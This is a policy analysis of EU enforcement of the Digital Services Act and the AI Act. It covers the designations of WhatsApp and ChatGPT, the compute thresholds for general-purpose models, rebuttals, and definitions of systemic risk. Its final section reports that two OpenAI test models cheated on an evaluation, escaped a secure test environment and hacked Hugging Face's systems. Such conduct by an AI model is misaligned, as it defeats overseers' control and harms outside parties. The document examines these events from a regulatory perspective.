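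Arimont (2026) told the Commission in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* that large platforms removed only 57% of the content that HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse, reported as illegal, even after the group used every available remedy. The share of internal complaints that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. The low removal rate makes it hard to believe that this share fell because platforms were making fewer mistakes to begin with. However, HateAid itself judged what was illegal, so some of the refusals may have been right.

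Academics have criticized the Commission's caution more harshly. In November 2025 Jóźwiak described the record as "low-hanging regulatory fruit". At that point, the Commission had issued findings on risk management only against marketplaces, where consumer law defines what is unsafe, and had avoided harder questions about fundamental rights on social media. The criticism is now partly out of date, because the findings on TikTok's design and on scams on Meta's platforms concern social media risks. But the Commission has not made a final decision on either, and scams are among the easier social media risks to judge because fraud is illegal.

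Her complaint about secrecy is less out of date. The Commission's list links to the full opening decision for only eight of the 18 proceedings: those against AliExpress, Temu, Pornhub and Stripchat, the first ones against X, Facebook and Instagram, and the one on TikTok Lite. It links to none of the four opening decisions from 2026. On 7 May 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, confirmed a finding of maladministration against the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Commission had refused to release X's risk assessment because it presumed that such reports are confidential, without examining that one. The secrecy also makes it harder for civil-society groups to help the Commission. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* pointed out that the decision against X relied on several packages of evidence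 from such groups, and they work better when they can see what a company has already admitted.

Jóźwiak also blames the design of the upper tier. Lawmakers gave the Commission sole power over systemic risks to avoid the delays seen in data protection cases under national regulators. But the Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade deals, and no other authority can take up a risk case that it delays. Its hesitation can therefore hold up cases across all 28 services.

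## WhatsApp and ChatGPT, services with mixed functions

The 45-million-user threshold applies only to services that fit the DSA's definitions of a platform or a search engine, which lawmakers wrote before chatbots became popular. In 2026 the Commission applied those definitions to WhatsApp, a messaging app that also has public channels, and ChatGPT, a chatbot that also searches the web. Both were clearly above the threshold. The hard part was deciding which part of each service to count and how far the heavier duties extend to the rest.

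### WhatsApp's public side

WhatsApp is mainly a private messaging app, but its Channels feature lets people and organisations send announcements to a wide audience, much as a social network does. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform because Channels had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land. In *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), the Commission called WhatsApp a "hybrid service" and confirmed that private messages and calls stay outside the platform rules. WhatsApp's heavier duties under the designation began in mid-May.

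Channels is a separate part of the app, so Meta can count the people who open it, which Zalando could not do for its partners' products.

The split protects private correspondence, but it treats the same material differently depending on where it appears. Meta must assess the risk of false rumours spreading on Channels, and probably of people forwarding them into private chats. It has no such duty for a rumour that starts in a private chat and stays there.

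### How a chatbot became a search engine

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at first answered only from what its model had absorbed in training. OpenAI launched its web search feature in October 2024. Users no longer have to switch it on, because the software itself selects the questions that need the live web, as Olaizola Rosenblat explained in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules* (2026). The DSA requires OpenAI to publish the number of people in the EU who use this feature:

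| Period or date | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Published on 27 April 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures appeared in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest is on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. If that latest figure counts each person once, about two in five people in the EU use ChatGPT search every month.

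The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, using a figure of 159.1 million users, which is more than Bing's 119 million but less than half of Google Search's 364 million. The public reasoning is very short. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission had not published the decision itself when the media law researcher Tobias Mast commented on it two days later.

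ChatGPT fits most of the definition of a search engine. It accepts queries on any subject, and a search engine may return results "in any format", so a written answer can count as a result. *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) calls the classification defensible for this reason, and because many people use chatbots as search engines. A search engine must also search "in principle" all websites. Site owners can keep their pages out of ChatGPT's results, but they can do the same with Google, which indexes only a fraction of the web.

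Lawmakers had also anticipated this case in the AI Act, adopted in 2024. They wrote in recital 119 that a chatbot can provide an online search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single answer.

The main legal objection is that the DSA covers only intermediaries, which handle other people's information. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University pointed out that a chatbot seems to produce most of its output itself, which is closer to editing than to passing on what others have published. The General Court weakened this objection in its Zalando judgment, where it held that a company can rewrite its sellers' listings and still be a platform. But that case concerned a host, and the listings still came at least partly from the sellers. A ChatGPT answer that draws on websites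 is similar, but one written entirely from the model's training is much harder to describe as someone else's information.

### What the platform label would have changed

The Commission could also have looked at ChatGPT as a platform. In *Between Search and Platform*, Toni Lorente and Kathrin Gardhouse of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, argued that it is partly one. Their best evidence is "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and documents and can publish for any registered user to find and open. This fits the definition of a platform, but ordinary prompts do not, because OpenAI does not show them to the public.

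Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so the Commission could not have applied the threshold to them without asking for a figure. If that number passes 45 million, the Commission could designate this part of ChatGPT as well, as it did with WhatsApp's Channels.

The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggested that one reason to avoid labelling ChatGPT a platform is that the label could extend the liability shield for hosts to its answers, as if users had supplied them, which would help OpenAI in court. This seems overstated, because the shield covers information that a user provides, and labelling the service a platform does not turn the model's sentences into a user's information. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are also hosts, the search label does not avoid the issue anyway.

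Whether ChatGPT is classed as a platform or a search engine affects OpenAI's duties. The DSA's ban on manipulative design and its specific duty to protect minors apply to platforms but not to search engines. OpenAI must still assess and reduce systemic risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, but the Commission will have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate rather than simply rely on a ban.

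### Whether ordinary conversation is covered

Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. They ask it to edit a letter, explain a concept or talk through a personal problem, and the model answers from its training. The Next Web, citing Politico, wrote that the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT for the names of local election candidates, but may not when the user discusses with it whom to vote for.

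Good arguments support the narrow reading. The 159.1 million figure counts only users of search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls those users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU audience. It also notes that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

The Commission's wording suggests that the designation is not limited to ChatGPT's search function. It designated "ChatGPT", not "ChatGPT search". It expressly excluded private messages when it designated WhatsApp, but its ChatGPT announcement contains no such exclusion. It also said it would gain powers to examine the functions behind the designated services and, where applicable, "any related system".

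The DSA's risk assessment duty also covers a service's "related systems", which could bring Grok into X's obligations. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's chat function could qualify as a related system, and this is the most convincing argument for applying the DSA to it. Lorente and Gardhouse argued that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it does not search the web, because it retrieves knowledge stored in the model. That stretches the definition too far, since the DSA requires a search of websites and a trained model contains none.

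A boundary based on search would also be hard to apply. WhatsApp's users can see whether they are reading a channel or a private chat, but a single ChatGPT conversation can mix answers that use web search with answers that don't. Someone might ask about a medicine's side effects and get an answer based on a search, then ask whether to stop taking it and get an answer from the model alone. The second answer could do more harm, so a risk assessment that covered only the first would be of little use.

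The Danish politician Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, fears that the strictest duties will not apply to the chatbot itself. She named emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design among the risks those duties would not cover. The Commission's first questions to OpenAI should show how broadly it interprets its decision.

### Duties written for lists and feeds

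Even where the DSA clearly applies, some of its duties fit a chatbot badly. Olaizola Rosenblat, who works on technology policy at New York University, examined two of them.

One duty is to offer recommendations that do not profile the user. A social network can do this with a chronological feed. ChatGPT draws on earlier conversations, and letting users switch off that memory might meet the requirement. But a user may reveal a job, an illness and a political opinion within a single conversation, and the answers will still reflect them. A chatbot that ignored what the user had just said would be nearly useless.

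The other is the advertising archive. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August, a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products might be relevant. The DSA requires disclosure when an advertisement targets "particular groups" of users, and OpenAI could argue that the hints describe conversations rather than people. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to issue guidelines requiring OpenAI to publish the hints. She has a good case, because they would show whether a company had asked to advertise in conversations where people describe their symptoms.

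### Ten months against two

The Commission designated Shein about two months after the company reported enough users to qualify. OpenAI published its first qualifying figure, 120.4 million, on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated ChatGPT just over ten months later.

Shein was plainly a marketplace, but the Commission first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. In October 2025 it said only that it was assessing the figures. A Commission source later told Agence Europe that ChatGPT was like a search engine because "it can redirect you to a website" (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). In April 2026 the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was still saying that officials had to judge language models "case-by-case", GDN Online reported.

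Some of this delay was reasonable, because ChatGPT was the first chatbot in the tier and the reasoning behind its designation will affect its competitors. The EU was also changing the rules on who supervises AI inside designated services. It published the new law five weeks before the designation, although the timing may be a coincidence.

According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had published a paper in 2023 on the options for designating ChatGPT, both the Commission and OpenAI had treated it as subject to the DSA's general search-engine duties since 2024. OpenAI did not contest the label, so ten months is a long time to confirm it.

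The published figures also lagged behind the real audience because they are six-month averages. If the number of users grew steadily between the two periods in 2025, it passed 45 million in early January 2025, while the average for the six months to March was still 41.3 million. The heavier duties start around the turn of 2027, about two years after ChatGPT probably crossed the threshold. This delay is longest for the fastest-growing services, which are also the ones regulators know least about.

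The Commission could have shortened the wait without a change to the law. It could have settled the classification in the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT was 3.7 million users short of the threshold, and asked OpenAI for updated figures. If it had then acted as quickly as it did with Shein, it would have designated ChatGPT in December 2025, and the duties would have started in about April 2026, eight months earlier.

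### Two laws in one product

Designation put ChatGPT under two sets of duties to manage systemic risk. The AI Act applies to the model, the trained software that produces the text, and the DSA applies to the service that people use. In *AI Act and DSA*, Theodoros Karathanasis explains that the AI Act ties systemic risk to what a model can do and how it spreads into other products, while the DSA covers platform-level risks.

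A model that can help someone design a dangerous virus poses a risk under the AI Act, whichever product contains it. If ChatGPT gives millions of people the wrong date for an election, that is a risk under the DSA, even if the model is not especially capable. Large-scale manipulation can fall under both laws, because it is among the dangers that the AI Act's guidance singles out and the DSA requires an assessment of harm to elections and civic debate. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, warned that very large services could face risk assessments under both laws at once.

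Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses this overlap. When an AI model or system is embedded in a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to it. The provider should then be presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model.

This presumption probably saves OpenAI little work. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot cancel a duty in its articles. The exception is wide, because the DSA was not written with loss of control over a model or autonomous hacking in mind. Other companies also build products on OpenAI's models, and an assessment of ChatGPT would not examine those products.

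National authorities normally check whether AI systems comply with the AI Act. Under recital 32 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the Commission takes over that role when an AI system is itself a designated platform or search engine, or is embedded in one. According to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*, the amended articles give this power exclusively to the AI Office, which also supervises the models.

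Recital 32 also describes the DSA's risk assessment, risk reduction and audits as the "first point of entry" for examining such a system. The Commission's DSA team may ask the AI Office for its opinion on any risk assessment made under the AI Act. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, but the two teams should coordinate so that they do not punish a company twice for the same conduct.

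For ChatGPT, this means that OpenAI's DSA risk assessment comes first and that the Commission supervises the model, the chatbot and the service. That is simpler than having a national authority check the chatbot separately. The weak point is that the DSA team "may" consult the AI Office but does not have to.

Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has proposed that the two teams share risk assessments. Each will hold information that the other needs, since the AI Office can learn how a model behaves in tests and the DSA team can learn how people use the finished service. Mast similarly thinks OpenAI's own assessment should consider real use in the EU as well as laboratory experiments.

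Graux and colleagues recommended joint guidance and the mutual recognition of assessments, such as those on data protection and fundamental rights. Recognition would save companies more work than sharing would, but it is riskier because an assessment can satisfy one law and still leave out the main risks covered by the other. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the AI Act guidance is "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights".

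The DSA lists effects on minors and mental well-being among its systemic risks, so The Next Web was too pessimistic in concluding that a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot may be covered by neither the DSA nor the AI Act. That gap exists only if ChatGPT's designation leaves out ordinary conversation, so the scope of the designation matters more than any arrangement for sharing files.

### Chatbots that do not search

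Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to enter the tier once they have enough users. Their makers will have some control over the count, because it depends on how many people receive search results. ChatGPT could lose three-quarters of its search users and still be above the threshold. But a chatbot with 60 million users would stay below it if it searched the web so rarely that just over a quarter of them never received a result.

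A companion app that never searches the web and keeps every conversation private is neither a search engine nor a platform. It would stay outside the tier even with 100 million users, although emotional dependency is a more obvious danger there than in a tool for looking things up. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the app has no users that the DSA counts. *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots From Aiding Violent Attacks*, published in Tech Policy Press, instead proposes adding a category to the DSA for chatbots, whether or not they spread information to the public.

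## The AI Act's tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk

A companion app that never searches the web can fall outside the DSA however many people use it, but the AI Act may still cover the model that generates its replies. The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. Developers of all such models have some basic duties, such as documenting the model. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Commission identifies mainly by the computation used in training, not by the number of users.

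### How a model enters the tier

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech does not count, however much computation its training took.

A general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Judging this for every new model would be slow, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The count includes the main training run and later stages such as fine-tuning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about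 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 of these chips would need a year to reach the threshold.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

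The heavier duties apply as soon as a model meets the test, without a Commission decision. Under the DSA, by contrast, a service has no upper-tier duties until four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Ways out, and another way in

A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must send its arguments with the notification. It bears the burden of proving that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. Most providers that try will probably argue that their model is not among the most advanced. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished, and will accept the arguments only if they "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

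The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The AI Act thus avoids the delay that the General Court cited when it rejected Amazon's proposal for a rebuttable user threshold.

The Commission will not accept the argument that a provider's safeguards make its model safe. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) read the law differently in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, arguing that a leading model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk and should then stay out of the tier. The Commission's position is more practical because safeguards can fail, and the upper tier obliges providers to maintain and test them. A provider that escaped the tier by adding safeguards would no longer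 have a legal duty to keep them.

The Commission can also place a model in the tier by decision. It can do this if a provider fails to notify it, or if it concludes that a model below the threshold has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In the second case it may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

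- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the training data and the computation used;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to have a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- its number of registered end users.

The DSA has no equivalent of this power. Under the reach criterion, a model's popularity can be a reason to place it in the tier even if its training took relatively little computation. But reaching 10,000 business users does not place a model in the tier automatically, because reach is only one of the factors the Commission has to weigh.

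A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets.

The Commission can change the computing threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The DSA's user threshold can change only in line with the EU's population.

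### Duties and powers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In the upper tier, the provider must also:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
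- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce risk continuously, from the start of the main training run until the model is no longer in use. The Act does not require a yearly independent audit like the DSA's.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, to demonstrate compliance. However, the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) points out that only official technical standards would give them a legal presumption that they comply. The Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

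Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require access to it, and order the provider to fix problems or withdraw the model from the EU market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even just for refusing an information request. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. For a large company, the 3% limit is half the DSA's 6%.

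### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He had found the Office very cooperative before August. The requests showed that the Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models qualified, prepared their documents and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

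By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had apparently not fined any model provider.

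The enforcement team is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Two months later, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, *The New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40 people and reported that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. By comparison, 138 people worked on the fee-funded part of the DSA in 2025. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like.

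Money constrains the AI Office more than the DSA team because the AI Act, unlike the DSA, does not provide for a yearly supervisory fee, so the AI Office has to compete for money from the EU's general budget. This makes it more important that the threshold exclude models that do not need close supervision.

The Commission had apparently not published its list of models by early December 2026, although it must have received notifications. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models are in the tier, whether any provider has rebutted the presumption, or whether the Commission has used Annex XIII.

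Outside attempts to fill the gap show how hard it is to count models. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) covers the training-data summaries that providers must publish for all general-purpose models, not just those in the upper tier. It found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was built from Luna, one summary may be enough, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same main training run as one model. The number of models in the tier therefore depends partly on how companies organise their training, much as user counts under the DSA depend on how companies design their sites.

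The AIAL researchers also found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Some providers may likewise fail to notify the Commission of models in the upper tier, in which case the AI Office would have to find those models itself. The missing summaries don't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba has failed to notify.

Even when a provider notifies the Commission, the Commission depends heavily on the provider's own figures. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computation and test results. Heim and Koessler argued that companies renting out computing power could confirm how much a developer used without revealing the developer's secrets. This would be harder for a developer that owns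 its data centres.

Small errors in estimating training computation should matter less than errors in counting users. Heim and Koessler found that the computation used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, about 13 weeks of growth makes up for an estimate that is 30% too low. A developer whose training runs are growing that fast will soon cross the threshold anyway, whereas a platform can stay near 45 million users for years.

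### A threshold from 2023

This growth also quickly makes the threshold outdated. If 10^25 FLOP marked the largest training runs of 2023 and computation kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs of 2026 would be 64 times as big, and a developer could cross the threshold with 1/64 of the computation the leaders used. Bertuzzi (2026) reported on 9 April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

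The AI Act's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts that this standard rises as models improve. The presumption, however, stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it. Each year it therefore covers more models that are not among the most advanced, and whose providers have a good case for leaving the tier.

Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move a computation threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. This is a reason to lower it. But as computation becomes cheaper, smaller companies cross the threshold, and supervising them all costs more. If experience also shows that models just above the threshold pose little danger, the regulator should raise it.

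Training methods have changed too. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, because in 2024 later stages usually added about 1% to the computation, and at most 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. They acknowledged that improvements made after the main run could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, with later improvements worth a fivefold increase in training computation, could therefore perform like one at the threshold while its counted computation stayed well below it. Hacker and colleagues cite advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in computing efficiency as challenges to the threshold.

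Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, according to Bertuzzi, but by April it had not committed to doing so. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, an undated web page, says the threshold is "currently under review". The Commission had apparently not adopted a new figure by early December.

There are reasons to be cautious about changing the threshold. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. If the threshold were raised, providers of models below the new level would no longer have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate a dangerous model under Annex XIII, but it would have to discover the danger without a notification from the provider.

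Heim and Koessler recommended using computation only as a first filter that triggers notification and closer examination. Tests of a model's capabilities would then determine which safeguards it needs. Under the AI Act, crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers notification and the full set of duties at once. An outdated threshold therefore burdens providers more, although the Commission says their measures should be proportionate to the risk. Lawmakers could keep 10^25 FLOP for notification and set a higher figure for the other duties. The AI Office would still hear about mid-sized models without having to supervise them all closely.

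### What a rebuttal asks of the regulator

If the Commission doesn't change the threshold, much of the classification of models will shift to rebuttals. The wording of this part of the AI Act closely follows the Digital Markets Act, so rulings on that law are the best guide to how courts will treat it. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. On 3 June 2026, in case T-1078/23, the EU General Court ruled on the Commission's treatment of two Meta services, Messenger and Facebook Marketplace.

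Meta tried to rebut the presumption for Messenger and failed. It argued that the service carried at most 5% of communications between businesses and consumers, and that 73% of people used more than one messaging service. The Commission rejected the first figure because Meta had not explained why it was relevant, and the second because it covered only Germany in 2021. The court agreed and held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong. It also refused to consider evidence that Meta had not first given to the Commission.

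The court ruled against the Commission on Marketplace. The Commission had counted people as business users, or "power sellers", if they posted at least 28 listings in a month, most of them in one category. On 31 July 2023 Meta capped listings at 20 a month per category, and at five for vehicles and property, so nobody could meet that definition any more. Meta told the Commission about the change before and after making it. In its decision of 5 September, the Commission nevertheless called the caps "future limitations" and wrote that people posting fewer listings "could still be considered business users depending on the factual circumstances". The court found this reasoning vague and hypothetical. It also held that the Commission was wrong to rely only on information from 2020 to 2022 when deciding what kind of service Marketplace was.

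The court annulled Marketplace's designation because the Commission had failed to explain why Marketplace still counted as a service for businesses. It did not rule on Meta's attempt to rebut the presumption, but the same duty to give proper reasons applies when the Commission rejects a rebuttal. In *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation*, the law firm De Bandt concluded that the presumptions remain strong, but that the Commission must decide on current facts and explain its decisions clearly.

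Those requirements would be harder to meet for AI models than for a marketplace. While the Commission is considering a case, the provider may improve its model and competitors may release better ones, which raises the standard for "most advanced". The Commission must also apply its own measures consistently. If it used a benchmark to identify the most advanced models and a provider's model scored well below them, it could not dismiss that result merely by saying that the model might still be dangerous.

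The procedure also takes time. For a handful of Meta's services, the Commission held at least six meetings with the company and sent it at least seven requests for information before Meta's formal notification. It then sent a preliminary view and received two letters in reply. Under the AI Act, a provider has the right to see a draft of any rejection, comment on it and consult the file.

If 20 providers a year filed rebuttals and each case occupied two officials for three months, the work would take ten person-years, or a quarter of a 40-person unit's annual capacity. Most of that time would go to models near the threshold, which the AI Office has least reason to worry about, because developers of the strongest models could not plausibly deny that theirs are among the most advanced.

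The burden on the Commission might turn out to be lighter, because the high standard of proof lets it reject weak cases quickly. It decided Messenger's case nine weeks after Meta's notification, without opening a deeper investigation. It does accept some cases, as it did for Gmail and Outlook. But under the AI Act, the Commission has to examine more evidence when a provider's case is stronger, and the outdated threshold is producing more strong cases. Raising the threshold would remove many of them at once.

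### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" means different things in the DSA and the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues compared the two laws and concluded that the DSA, the older one, identifies systemic risk better.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | None, but four groups of risks to assess | A single definition in Article 3 |
| Source of the risk | The design, functioning or use of a very large service | Capabilities found in the most advanced models |
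| Effect | Harm to rights, elections, minors, health and similar interests | A significant impact on the EU market, which may result from harm to similar interests |
| How it spreads | Among the users of a service | From a model into the products built on it |

The AI Act's most restrictive condition is that the risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues considered three readings and reluctantly chose the middle one, under which a risk qualifies if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. If the condition meant that only the most advanced models posed a given type of risk, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it covered anything that advanced models can do, such as writing text, nearly every harm would qualify.

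On that reading, a very harmful risk can fall outside the definition. For example, an old model and a new one might both unfairly reject 5% of qualified job applicants from a minority group. If employers across Europe used either model, the harm could reach millions of people, but it would not be specific to advanced models. The same harm would count as a risk to fundamental rights under the DSA if it arose on a designated platform. Hacker and colleagues also point to non-frontier image models that people use to make fake nude pictures.

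The requirement of an impact on the "Union market" is similarly difficult to apply, because discrimination or damage to democratic debate may have little measurable economic effect. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which fundamental rights are part of how the EU has constructed its market. The definition supports this reading by including harm to fundamental rights as a possible source of market impact, but a court could still require a separate effect on the market.

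The code of practice narrows the focus further by naming four risks that providers must consider: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give these the same attention.

Their best proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the rule that decides which models are covered. Lawmakers could then acknowledge that many models can cause systemic harm, and that a threshold limits the duties to some of them to spare small companies and concentrate the regulator's resources. The DSA already does this by setting the user threshold in one article and listing the risks in another. The AI Act combines the two, which implies that a model outside the tier cannot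 pose a systemic risk.

Hacker and colleagues also warn of a "moving target", in which a model loses its systemic-risk status when better models appear, although its risks have not changed. This danger is probably smaller than they suggest, because the Commission's guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and describe no automatic exit for a model that competitors later overtake. However, a provider releasing an equally capable model a year later could use the higher standard to argue that its model should not have systemic-risk status.

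### Models that nobody has released yet

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan reported that the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned about the incident from a company blog post.

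It is unclear whether the Act applied, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Uuk noted in October that *The New York Times* had therefore described the breach as a murky area for enforcement.

The Commission's guidelines support wider coverage. They treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run, the duty to assess risk as lasting throughout that life, and later development by the same provider as part of the same model. If a company is testing a new version of a model it already sells in the EU, the Commission can therefore argue that the tests are covered. For a model that the company intends to sell but has not yet released, the Commission can point to the duty to notify before training ends, which would make little sense if the law applied only after release. The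 guidelines do not bind the courts, though, and a company could reply that the definition excludes its model until release.

The Commission's case is weakest for a model that a company never intends to sell. In recital 97, lawmakers excluded a company's purely internal use of its own model, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. If such a model hacked another company and exposed its users' data, the exclusion would probably no longer apply, because people's rights would be affected, but the harm would already have happened. Before then, the developer might have had no duty under the Act to assess the risk, even if it had trained the model with far more than 10^25 FLOP.
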